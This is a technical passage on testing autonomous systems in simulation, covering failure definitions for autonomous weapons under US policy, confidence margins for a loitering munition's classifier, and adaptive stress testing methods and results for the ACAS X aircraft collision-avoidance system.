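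Other measures have similar problems. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) look for scenarios in which self-driving cars make each other change their plans. One of the driving programs they tested also revises its plan during ordinary turns, and the other computes a new path at every control step, so a raw count of new plans would rise even on an empty road. They count a change only if another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign probably caused it. For the second program, the new path must also differ enough from the old one. This count still measures interaction, and many interactions are harmless.

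The search can also reduce the distance by causing collisions that the system under test can't avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment. In the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues, the program steers other vessels towards the ship under test, so the reward discourages those vessels from changing course abruptly. Adaptive stress testing rewards the search for choosing probable disturbances.

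A poorly designed score mostly just wastes simulations if the tester checks for the failure event separately. The ARCH-COMP organisers rerun the inputs that teams submit, and they could not confirm some failures reported by the tool FalCAuN, which misses some of what happens between its sampling points. Such a check still depends on a correct requirement, and "never strike the wrong target" is much harder to write as a formula than a 5-metre limit.

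## What counts as failure for an autonomous weapon

In a collision-avoidance test, a smaller miss distance is always worse. A weapon has to hit something, so a miss distance of zero may mean that it worked. The same explosion in the same place can be a success or a failure, depending on what stood there, whether the weapon was still inside its permitted area and time, and whether anyone had authorised the attack. The tester has to add facts about identities and orders to the simulation, because a search cannot detect these failures from positions and speeds alone.

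### The official definitions

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines a *failure* as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include coding errors, human mistakes, and enemy countermeasures such as jamming and decoys. A weapon that attacks a decoy has therefore failed even if its software ran as written. The definition also covers cases where the weapon worked but its operators thought it had not.

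An *unintended engagement* is a narrower category that covers the use of force on "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" to attack. It also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) and the commander's intent allow. So a strike on the intended tank can count as one if it kills too many people nearby.

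The 2012 version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists described when it came out, counted only force that resulted in damage. The 2023 version drops that condition. If a munition dives at an ambulance and misses by 20 metres, the attack meets the 2023 definition but not the 2012 one. A search should therefore treat the attack itself as the failure event, whether or not the warhead hits anything.

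The directive also rules out the easiest way to avoid wrongful attacks, which is never to fire. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, though the directive gives no figure for those levels.

Whether a strike is a failure also depends on whether the weapon was allowed to select its own targets. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and "any tank of this model" does not qualify as a specific group. If a weapon destroys an enemy tank that no operator had selected, the strike is a failure for a semi-autonomous weapon but may be correct behavior for an autonomous one.

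These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the latest available. The memorandum also defines terms of its own, including "robustness", which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. This is different from the robustness value that falsification tools compute. A tester who applied the memorandum's definition literally would have to search beyond the conditions the designers had planned for.

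Officials and analysts also disagree about which software counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 campaign against Iran. If such software is part of the system under test, putting a wrong target on a list is a failure event. Otherwise, the test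 begins after someone has accepted the list, and a munition that accurately hits a wrongly listed building passes the test.

### Seven failure events as checkable conditions

Let $E(o,t)$ mean that at time $t$ the weapon passes the last point where it could break off an attack on object $o$. Let $V(t)$ be the set of objects it is permitted to attack at time $t$, $A$ the permitted area, and $[t_0,t_1]$ the permitted period.

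| Failure event | Condition | What the simulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a wrong object | $E(o,t)$ and $o \notin V(t)$ | What each object really is, and which ones the commander or operator meant to attack |
| Attacking outside the permitted area or time | $E(o,t)$ with $o$ outside $A$ or $t$ outside $[t_0,t_1]$, and no new approval from the operator | True positions, true time, every approval |
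| Continuing after an abort order | $E(o,t)$ with $t > t_{\text{abort}} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the time allowed for stopping | When the operator sent the order and whether it arrived |
| Missing a real threat | A threat stays in $V(t)$ and within reach for $h$ seconds, and the weapon does not attack it | Which objects are threats, and what they would do if left alone |
| Firing on friends | $E(o,t)$ and $o$ is on the weapon's own side | Who controls each object, including captured equipment |
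| Wasting munitions on decoys | More than $k$ munitions go to decoys, or too few remain when a real threat arrives | Which objects are decoys, and the remaining stock |
| Provoking an unwanted exchange | The other side opens fire, and does not do so when the tester repeats the run without the weapon's action | How the other side would respond |

Some of these conditions depend on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the abort clock starts when the operator sends the order or when the weapon receives it. If it starts on receipt, a weapon with a jammed radio link can never fail this test, because the order never arrives. Starting it when the operator sends the order fits the directive better, because the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure.

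The area condition must use the weapon's true position because an enemy can feed the weapon false satellite-navigation signals. A weapon that relies on satellite navigation may then calculate that it is well inside the permitted area while it is attacking a village two kilometres outside. If a weapon cannot finish within its limits, the directive gives it two options: end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. A run that ends in either way passes.

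Friendly fire is a special case of attacking a wrong object, but it needs its own search. A search for attacks on any wrong object will tend to find the kind that is easiest to produce, perhaps hundreds of strikes on farm vehicles, and may never find the rarer cases of friendly fire.

One shot at a decoy may be acceptable for the sake of safety, so the decoy condition limits the number of such shots. It could also limit their cost. If an interceptor costs $100,000 and the decoy $1,000, the defender loses money with every successful shot. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that includes "winning the cost exchange" in the planned US command's mission.

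Provocation is the hardest event to check because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The tester has to run each scenario twice, once with the weapon's action and once without it, and the result is only as reliable as the model of the other side. When that side also uses autonomous weapons, escalation depends on how the two systems interact.

### A loitering munition with a classifier

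A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical example, one has permission to attack air-defence radar vehicles in a certain area for 40 minutes. Its *classifier*, a neural network that sorts the objects in the camera image, gives each vehicle a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is a radar vehicle. The munition dives if the confidence is at least 0.90 for three frames in a row. The tester wants to find conditions in which it would dive at a lorry.

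The failure condition is the first in the table, $E(o,t)$ and $o \notin V(t)$. The simulator can check it because the tester placed the lorry in the scene and labelled it as a lorry. That label has to stay separate from the classifier's output, or the test would compare the classifier with itself.

The classifier's confidence can supply a graded measure for the search to follow. Let $W$ be the set of objects that the munition may not attack and $s_o(t)$ its confidence, in frame $t$, that object $o$ is a radar vehicle. The margin is

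$$M = 0.90 - \max_{o \in W}\ \max_{t}\ \min\big(s_o(t),\ s_o(t+1),\ s_o(t+2)\big).$$

The minimum is the confidence level sustained for three frames, and the two maxima give the highest such level across all moments and wrong objects. The munition dives at a wrong object if $M$ is zero or negative, and leaves them all alone if $M$ is positive.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
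| Lorry at noon | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Same lorry, low sun | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.70 | −0.01 |

In both runs the highest three-frame level comes from frames 3 to 5. At noon it is 0.86, just short of the threshold. With a low sun it is 0.91, and the munition dives. The search can continue from the noon run by varying the sun's angle, the direction of approach or the lorry's load. The measure has to match the firing rule exactly. Using only the highest single score would have given the noon run a margin of −0.03, indicating a dive that never happened.

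If a black-box system does not output the classifier's confidence, the tester has to use behaviour that is visible from outside, such as how long the munition keeps its camera on a lorry or how far it turns towards the lorry. These signs are coarser than a confidence score, and they may appear only shortly before the munition dives.

### How a search can exploit the margin

A search that minimises $M$ looks for high confidence in a wrong object, regardless of how much harm a strike on it would do. A burnt-out radar vehicle in an empty field looks much like a working one and might reach a confidence of 0.89, while a full bus might reach 0.60. The search would then concentrate on the wreck, even though striking it would waste a munition and hurt nobody. Separate searches for wrecks, civilian vehicles and friendly vehicles would prevent this, but would require more simulation.

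The search can also exploit timing. If the simulator counts whatever is at the point of impact as the object attacked, the search can move a lorry under a munition that is already committed to its dive, and no classifier could prevent that strike. Defining $E(o,t)$ by the last moment at which the munition can break off excludes such cases. But if a munition cannot turn away during its last ten seconds, this definition would not count anything that happens in those ten seconds as a failure, even though committing so early is itself a weakness. The tester should therefore report the length of that period alongside the failures.

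The search can also exploit unrealistic camera noise. If it can set every pixel independently, it may find a speckled pattern that raises the confidence to 0.99 but that no real camera would produce. A disturbance model fitted to real cameras removes these patterns, but it may also exclude images that a weapon could encounter, because an enemy can use paint and netting to make a lorry look unlike anything in the recorded data.

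Engineers can improve the margin without improving the weapon. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would turn the low-sun failure into a pass with a margin of 0.04, but the classifier would be no better at telling lorries from radar vehicles. If confidence held at 0.93 for a real radar vehicle under camouflage netting, the munition would attack it at the old threshold but not at the new one. A munition that never dives makes no wrongful attacks, so the tester also needs a margin for real targets, equal to the sustained confidence level minus the threshold. The tester has to search for both wrongful attacks and missed targets.

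The scale of the confidence also matters, because many neural networks produce scores very close to 0 or 1. If a change in the scene raises the confidence in a lorry from 0.00001 to 0.001, the odds grow a hundredfold, but $M$ falls by less than 0.001. Converting each score $s$ and the threshold to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, makes the change visible, because the lorry's score then moves from −11.5 to −6.9, against a threshold of 2.2.

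### Requirements that resist a formula

All of this assumes that the tester can say which objects belong in $W$. That is easy for a lorry. But if the crew of a radar vehicle is climbing out with their hands up, the classifier would still be right to give "radar vehicle" a score of 0.99, even though the law of war protects people who are surrendering. The tester can add this case by hand once someone has thought of it, but other requirements are hard to write down even after someone has thought of them.

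*Proportionality* is the rule in the law of war that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A formula for proportionality would need a common unit for civilian lives and military advantage, and none exists. Whether an attack was lawful also depends on what the commander could have known beforehand, so a simulator's record of who died is not enough to decide it. Testers would also need a record of the information available before the attack and a standard for what a reasonable commander would have concluded from it.

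*Hostile intent*, in rules of engagement, usually means a threat to use force imminently. In a simulation, the tester's script labels a boat approaching a warship at 30 knots as "attacker" or "fisherman". If the script makes attackers approach fast and ignore radio calls, a weapon can pass the test by responding to speed and silence. It might then fire on a fisherman with a broken radio and ignore an attacker who answers politely.

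A commander's purpose is often broader than the order that expresses it. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a bridge to stop an armoured column, and the column turns back before the munition arrives. The strike would still match the order, but it might destroy a bridge that the commander's own troops now need. The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what "commanders or operators" intended, so it is ambiguous when the two intended different things. It also seems to exclude a strike on a building that the operator deliberately targeted after mistaking it for a barracks.

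In US policy, human judgment refers to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much of this judgment happens before launch, and there may be no operator to consult during the run, so the tester has to reconstruct it from orders and limits.

### Whether proxies are good enough

A tester can replace each of these requirements with a *proxy*, a simpler condition that a program can check. The proxy for proportionality might be a fixed limit on the number of civilians within the blast radius, and the proxy for hostile intent might be a combination of speed, course and distance.

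There is a good case that proxies are enough for testing. Aviation already relies on one, the near mid-air collision, and searches that use it find faults worth fixing. A proxy also does not need to resolve borderline cases. If a search finds a munition diving at a marked ambulance, people can see that something is wrong without a theory of proportionality. Military lawyers and commanders can review a few dozen of the less obvious runs, judging each one without having to write a general rule. The Department of Defense assumes that some of this is possible, since its policy makes its research chief and its chief AI officer responsible for turning its ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements".

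The opposing argument is that a search finds only what its proxy measures. Lawyers who review the results see the runs that scored badly, and a strike on a correctly classified but surrendering crew does not score badly. Repairs make the problem worse, because once engineers have removed every failure the proxy can detect, only those it cannot detect remain. These are unlikely to be rare, since the situations that are hardest to define, such as fighters among civilians or an attacker posing as a fisherman, are also hard for a weapon, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create them.

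Proxies are adequate for finding faults and rejecting a bad weapon, but they give little support to a claim that a weapon complies with the law, because that claim depends on the cases they leave out. Testers could find some of these cases by giving reviewers a random sample of passing runs as well as the failures. If the reviewers object to some of the passes, the proxy needs changing. A small sample can reveal common omissions but will usually miss rare ones.

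Even a good proxy can go out of date quickly. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues point out in *Software-Defined Defence* (2026) that the logic enforcing a software-defined platform's rules of engagement can be changed without changing the hardware. If a new rule removes a class of vehicle from the permitted targets, runs that used to pass become failures. The tester then has to recompute old results and probably repeat the search.

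### Who decides which failures are worse

A change that prevents wrongful attacks often causes the weapon to miss more real threats. Suppose that a fleet of the loitering munitions above meets 100 radar vehicles and 900 other vehicles in simulation, with these results:

| Firing threshold | Wrongful attacks | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 40 |

If each missed threat counts as 1 and each wrongful attack as $w$, the totals from the loosest threshold to the strictest are $18w+5$, $9w+12$ and $w+40$. The middle threshold has the lowest total when $w$ is between about 0.8 and 3.5, and the strictest has the lowest above 3.5. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.90 has therefore weighted wrongful attacks against missed threats, perhaps without noticing.

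The right threshold also depends on where the munitions are used. At 0.90 they attack 88% of radar vehicles and 1% of other vehicles, and about one attack in 11 is wrongful. In a city with 10 radar vehicles and 9,900 others, the same rates would produce about nine correct attacks and 99 wrongful ones, so a threshold that officials approved for open desert would be indefensible there.

The Department of Defense divides this decision among several people. Its under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The director of operational test and evaluation judges whether testing gives enough confidence in the systems that office oversees. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a manned base against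 incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Commanders then add their own limits through the rules of engagement. None of these provisions specifies how many missed threats would justify one wrongful attack.

Outsiders can rarely see how officials have struck the balance. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has since addressed notification of waivers. Kane and Chaudhry write that a Pentagon board gained the power to waive testing requirements not written into law, and that the June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office responsible for it. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI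 oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

An enemy will rank the failures differently again. In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in an allied country after a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause one. Such an adversary may gain less from making a weapon miss than from making it hit a bus in the country that hosts it. A tester who gives missed threats the highest priority could devote most of the search to failures that this enemy has little interest in causing.

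## How adaptive stress testing finds the most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the failure that is most probable under the disturbance model, so it keeps searching after it finds a first failure, whereas a falsification tool can stop at the first run that breaks the requirement. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and the later, longer *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and colleagues) gives the mathematics.

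Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulator at that moment, $T$ the last step and $E$ the set of states that count as the failure event. The objective is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E .$$

The probability of each disturbance may depend on the current state, so the model can make a sharp turn less likely for an aircraft that is already climbing. Given the state, the disturbances must be independent from one step to the next, or multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong probability for the path. The tester fixes the starting state before the search begins, and its probability is not included in the path's probability. The search therefore looks for the most probable failure from that starting state, and that state may itself be rare.

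### A reward in three parts

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turned the product and the constraint into rewards:

| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step before the end | $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ |
| End of a run that fails | A fixed bonus $R_E$, zero or more |
| End of a run that does not fail | $-d$, where $d$ is the miss distance |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the path with the largest sum of log-probabilities also has the largest product of probabilities. (Lee and colleagues credit this step to the convexity of the logarithm, but it only requires the logarithm to be increasing.) Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. If each of fifty steps has a probability of 0.1, the product is $10^{-50}$ and its logarithm is about −115. Corso and colleagues describe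 an alternative for general optimisers that subtracts a multiple of the probability itself from the cost. For a path this long, the probability would be negligible compared with a miss distance in feet unless the multiplier were enormous.

The bonus and the miss distance enforce the constraint. Until the search finds a failure, the miss distance guides it towards one. After that, the search can increase its total reward only by finding a more probable failure, because the bonus is the same for minor and severe collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds a measure of severity, so that the search favours failures that are serious as well as likely.

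### Three gusts of wind

Suppose three gusts hit a drone, one per step. Each is a draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the drone fails if they add up to at least 4.5. About one random run in 213 fails. The probability density of three gusts is

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (2\pi)^{-3/2}\, e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2)/2},$$

so the most probable failure is the one with the smallest sum of squares.

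| Gusts | Sum of squares | Log-density | Density relative to the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6.75 | −6.13 | 1 |
| 2.25, 2.25, 0 | 10.13 | −7.82 | 1/5 |
| 3, 1.5, 0 | 11.25 | −8.38 | 1/9 |
| 4.5, 0, 0 | 20.25 | −12.88 | 1/854 |

All four paths break the drone, and a falsification tool could return any of them. AST should return three gusts of 1.5, which are about 850 times more probable than one gust of 4.5 in otherwise calm air. An engineer is also less likely to dismiss three moderate gusts in a row as a freak event than a single huge gust.

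The example also shows why the size of the bonus matters. Suppose the bonus is zero and the miss distance is the amount by which the sum of the gusts falls short of 4.5. Three gusts of 1.5 then score −6.13. Three gusts of 1 don't break the drone, but they score −5.76, from a log-density of −4.26 and a miss distance of 1.5. This is the best score of any run, so a perfect optimiser would return a run with no failure. Any bonus above 0.375 corrects this, and a bonus above about 7.1 makes even the single huge gust score higher than every safe run. Lee and colleagues state the general condition that the gap between the bonus and the miss-distance penalty has to be large enough. Later work on cars used very large penalties, such as 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre of distance.

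Because gusts vary continuously, $p$ is a density, and its value depends on the unit of measurement. A calm step has a density of 0.40 here and lowers the total by 0.92. If the tester recorded the same gusts in a unit ten times larger, the density would be 3.99 and every calm step would raise the total by 1.38. The choice of unit makes no difference when all runs have the same length. But a run ends as soon as a failure occurs, so the unit can bias the search towards early or late failures.

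### Tree search with random-number seeds

For three gusts, a few lines of algebra give the most likely path to failure. A real simulator has no such formula, and Lee's team could not even read the state of the ACAS X program inside theirs, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead.

A computer's random number generator starts from an integer called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step the search supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then moves forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance, whether the failure event has happened, and the miss distance. For example, seed 4071 might produce a gust of 1.4, and seed 882 might produce a gust of 1.7 at the next step. The search does not receive the gust values. It records the resulting situation as the list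 [4071, 882] and can return there at any time by resetting the simulator and supplying the same two seeds. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) adopts this technique for planning reliability tests, where each simulation may require a lot of computation but has to be exactly reproducible.

*Monte Carlo tree search* decides which seeds to try. The tree begins at the starting state, and each branch is a seed. Every run goes as follows:

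1. From the starting state, the program follows seeds already in the tree. At each state it either reuses an old seed or adds a new random one.
2. When it reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds that state.
3. It completes the run with random seeds, which amounts to ordinary Monte Carlo sampling from that point on.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average total for each seed it followed within the tree.

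There are billions of possible seeds. If the program tried a new one every time, it would never revisit a branch and would learn nothing about it. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new seed at a state only while the number already tried there is below $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that state. In the ACAS X tests, $k$ was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 180 after 1,000. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 would allow only about 5 seeds and 16 seeds, respectively, so the search would go deeper into fewer branches.

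When the program reuses a seed $x$ from state $s$, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $c$ controls exploration. Say that after 100 visits to a state, seed A has an average of −20 over 40 tries and seed B has an average of −60 over two. With $c=100$, the value used in the ACAS X tests, A scores 14 and B scores 92, so the program tries B. If B still averages −60 after 18 more tries, its score falls to −11 and the program goes back to A.

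An average score is poorly suited to this problem because the tester wants the single best path. A seed that leads to one high-scoring failure and fifty safe runs will have a poor average. Lee and colleagues therefore store the best complete run separately, including the random part that is never added to the tree, and return that run at the end.

The tree helps because the search can reuse a good start to a run. A random run produces three gusts within 0.1 of 1.5 about once in 57,000 attempts. A single gust falls in that range about once in 38, so a search that could identify each good gust immediately would need little more than a hundred tries. Tree search needs somewhere between these two numbers, because it has to evaluate the first gust by the outcomes of whole runs.

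Seeds also have two drawbacks. Consecutive seeds, such as 4071 and 4072, produce unrelated disturbances, so the program can't reduce a gust from 1.6 to 1.5 by changing the seed slightly and can only draw a new one. A genetic algorithm could make that change if it worked on the gusts directly. One seed also sets every disturbance in a step, so a seed that gives one pedestrian a useful swerve may give another a pointless and improbable one.

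AdaStress, an AST software package released under a NASA open-source licence, supports seeds through its "black-box" interface. It also has a "gray-box" interface for simulators that let the search read and set the random variables directly.

### Neural networks that choose the disturbances

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network that outputs the mean and spread of a distribution of disturbances for the next step. The program draws a disturbance from that distribution at each step until the run ends, and repeats this for a batch of runs. It then adjusts the network to make disturbances more likely if they led to a higher total reward than expected. The training methods limit the size of each adjustment because one bad batch could otherwise ruin the policy. Unlike a search over seeds, this training can weaken a gust gradually and move one pedestrian without moving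 another.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In the table, a call is one step of the simulator, and a reward closer to zero means the disturbances were less unusual.

| Set-up | Tree search, calls per run | Deep learning, calls | Tree search, reward | Deep learning, reward |
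|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m away | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found a less unusual collision than tree search each time. Part of the gap came from small sensor errors that tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, tree search's reward in the first set-up would have been −71, close to the network's −62.

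The evidence on speed is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says deep learning needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did, but it multiplies the average number of calls per tree search by 100 to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the claim holds for only two of the three set-ups. Counted per run, as in the table, deep learning needed about a sixth as many calls as tree search in the first set-up and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. The count for tree search also stops at the first collision, not at the best one.

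Koren and colleagues based the reward on the Mahalanobis distance rather than the log-probability. For a single gust, this distance is its size in standard deviations, and a disturbance at distance $M$ was penalized by $\log(1+M)$. Under that rule, three gusts of 1.5 would have a total penalty of 2.7 and one gust of 4.5 would have a penalty of 1.7, so the search would choose the single gust even though it is 850 times less probable. Later papers used $M$ itself as the penalty, which makes the two paths equal. For normally distributed disturbances, the correct penalty is $M^2/2$. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a reward proportional to the log-probability, but its own driving example uses the distance. A tester who reads "most likely failure" in a report should check which formula the search used.

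Another drawback of the 2019 network was that it needed the simulator's state as input, so it couldn't treat the simulator as a black box. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed that requirement with a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its only inputs are its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions. These are enough because the car always behaves the same way given the same start and the same disturbances.

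A single recurrent network can also search a whole range of starting conditions. In this test, five numbers set the starting positions and speeds. Splitting each number's range in two gives 32 regions, and splitting it in three gives 243, each of which would otherwise need its own search. One network trained over the full range found a collision in all 32 regions when the tester sampled several starts in each, and its most probable collision did not start at any region's centre. When started only at the 32 centres, it found collisions from 25 of them, compared with 30 for separately trained recurrent networks and 21 for tree search. The single network therefore covered the full range but was somewhat less reliable at particular points than the separately trained networks.

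Deep learning depends heavily on the miss distance. In the gust example, the log-probability is highest when the air is calm, so a network that has not yet found a failure tends towards harmless weather. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) removed the miss distance from the crossing problem. Tree search still found a collision, but deep learning found none in 100 rounds of training. When they halved the time step, which raised the number of decisions in a run from 50 to 100, tree search found no collision either.

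Go-Explore, a method developed for difficult video games, still found collisions. It stores points that earlier runs reached, picks one that looks promising or that it has rarely visited, replays the disturbances that lead there and then explores at random. The collisions it found were not especially probable, so Koren and Kochenderfer improved them with the *backward algorithm*, which trains a network on the last step of a known failure, then on the last two, and so on back to the start. Because the network is always close to a failure while it learns, training can focus on making the path more probable. This second stage improved the failures from all three methods, which suggests using one method to find a failure and another to refine it.

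By late 2026 researchers were still using both approaches to hidden state. Sitorus and colleagues chose a recurrent network for their ship tests, in which the search steers several other vessels. To keep their courses plausible, it gives each vessel a new waypoint when it reaches the previous one, instead of setting its rudder at every moment. The researchers could also use the trained network to test another version of the collision-avoidance software. A list of seeds is less useful for this because it records only one path, and the new version may respond differently at the second step.

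### Searching two simulators at once

Engineers who replace an old system often care more about finding cases where only the new one fails than about whether it can fail at all. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search both systems together to find these cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Running AST on the new system alone and replaying each failure on the old one might turn up only encounters in which both systems fail, because the search would not take the old system into account.

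The method runs two copies of the simulator that differ only in the system under test, and gives both the same seed at every step. Let $r_1$ be the final reward from the new system's simulator under the usual rule, so that it equals $R_E$ after a failure and $-d_1$ otherwise, and let $r_2$ be the same for the old system. The total reward is

$$r_1 - r_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right).$$

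The total is highest when the new system fails, the old one stays well clear of failure, and the disturbances are probable in both simulators. Together, the two simulators behave like one larger simulator that accepts seeds, so the tree search works unchanged, though it takes twice as long. In the tests on ACAS X and TCAS, the search took three hours on one processor for each starting encounter.

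While the two systems behave alike, the same seed produces the same disturbances in both simulators. Once their advisories differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot commands. An engineer has to check for this before attributing a failure to the software, because the new system may have failed only after its pilot made a turn that the other pilot did not. The subtraction also means that the reward grows with the old system's miss distance even when neither system fails. With a small bonus, the search could therefore return encounters in which both systems are safe and the old one is only safer.

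The differential version makes it easy to set known problems aside. The ACAS X developers already knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against an advisory can cause a near mid-air collision, so Lee and colleagues penalized such encounters to steer the search toward others.

### What the method takes for granted

AST ranks failures using the disturbance model, and rare failures depend on extreme values, for which testers have the least data. If the gusts followed a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but produces huge values far more often, one gust of 4.5 would be 1.6 times more probable than three gusts of 1.5. AST would then return the single large gust, even though the drone and the failure event were the same. The model also assumes that gusts are independent. Real gusts tend to come in spells, which would make three moderate gusts more probable than the model implies. Koren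 and colleagues list accurate models of everyone in the scenario among the method's requirements.

The simulator also has to be repeatable. Tree search returns to a state by replaying the seeds that led to it, so every random number has to come from the generator that the search controls, including any that the system under test draws. If a simulator's results depend on the timing of parallel processes, replaying the same seeds can lead to a different state. The tree's averages would then combine results from different states, and the tester might be unable to reproduce the failure that the search reports.

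The basic method returns one path. If that path is the most probable failure, its probability is an upper limit for every other single failure from the same start, though not for their total. But the search may have settled on a path that small changes can't improve while a better one lies elsewhere, and the tester can't tell from the output which has happened. In their differential tests, Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each search. Nothing in the reward makes those ten differ from each other, so in the gust example they could all be slight variations on three gusts of 1.5.

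## What the search found in the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

While the FAA was still developing ACAS X, Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing (AST) on several prototypes and reported the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) it found to the developers. They searched encounters involving two and three aircraft, then compared ACAS X with TCAS.

### The simulated encounters

The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of American air traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built it from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to Katz and colleagues. One part of the model draws the aircraft's starting positions, speeds and headings. The other draws the second-by-second changes in climb, turn and speed, which were the disturbances the search could choose. Every aircraft carried the same collision-avoidance software, which the FAA supplied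 as a compiled program, and the sensors had no noise.

The simulated pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and any later change to it after three. During those delays they kept flying as they had intended, or kept following the previous advisory. Advisories controlled only vertical movement, so the search could still turn an aircraft towards the other while its pilot was complying.

The team had no radar-based model for three aircraft, so it spaced them evenly around a circle and pointed them all at the centre, timed to meet after about 40 seconds.

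| Search | Starting encounters | Runs per encounter | Encounters in which the search found an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The search could steer 18 of the 100 encounters in the first row to an NMAC by choosing the pilots' commands, so the 18 is not a failure rate of 18%. In the other 82, either no NMAC was possible or the search missed it.

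In a separate timed test on a laptop, the team gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, and random sampling found none. However, both methods had to work from fixed starting conditions. At the rate Lincoln Laboratory measured for a later version of ACAS Xa, a tester who drew a new encounter for every run could expect about 35 NMACs in 200,000 runs (the first row's total). This estimate is rough because the laboratory's simulations may have differed in other ways too. The timed test shows that AST is much better than random sampling at finding out whether a given encounter can end in an NMAC, but it doesn't show that random sampling would find none across the whole traffic model.

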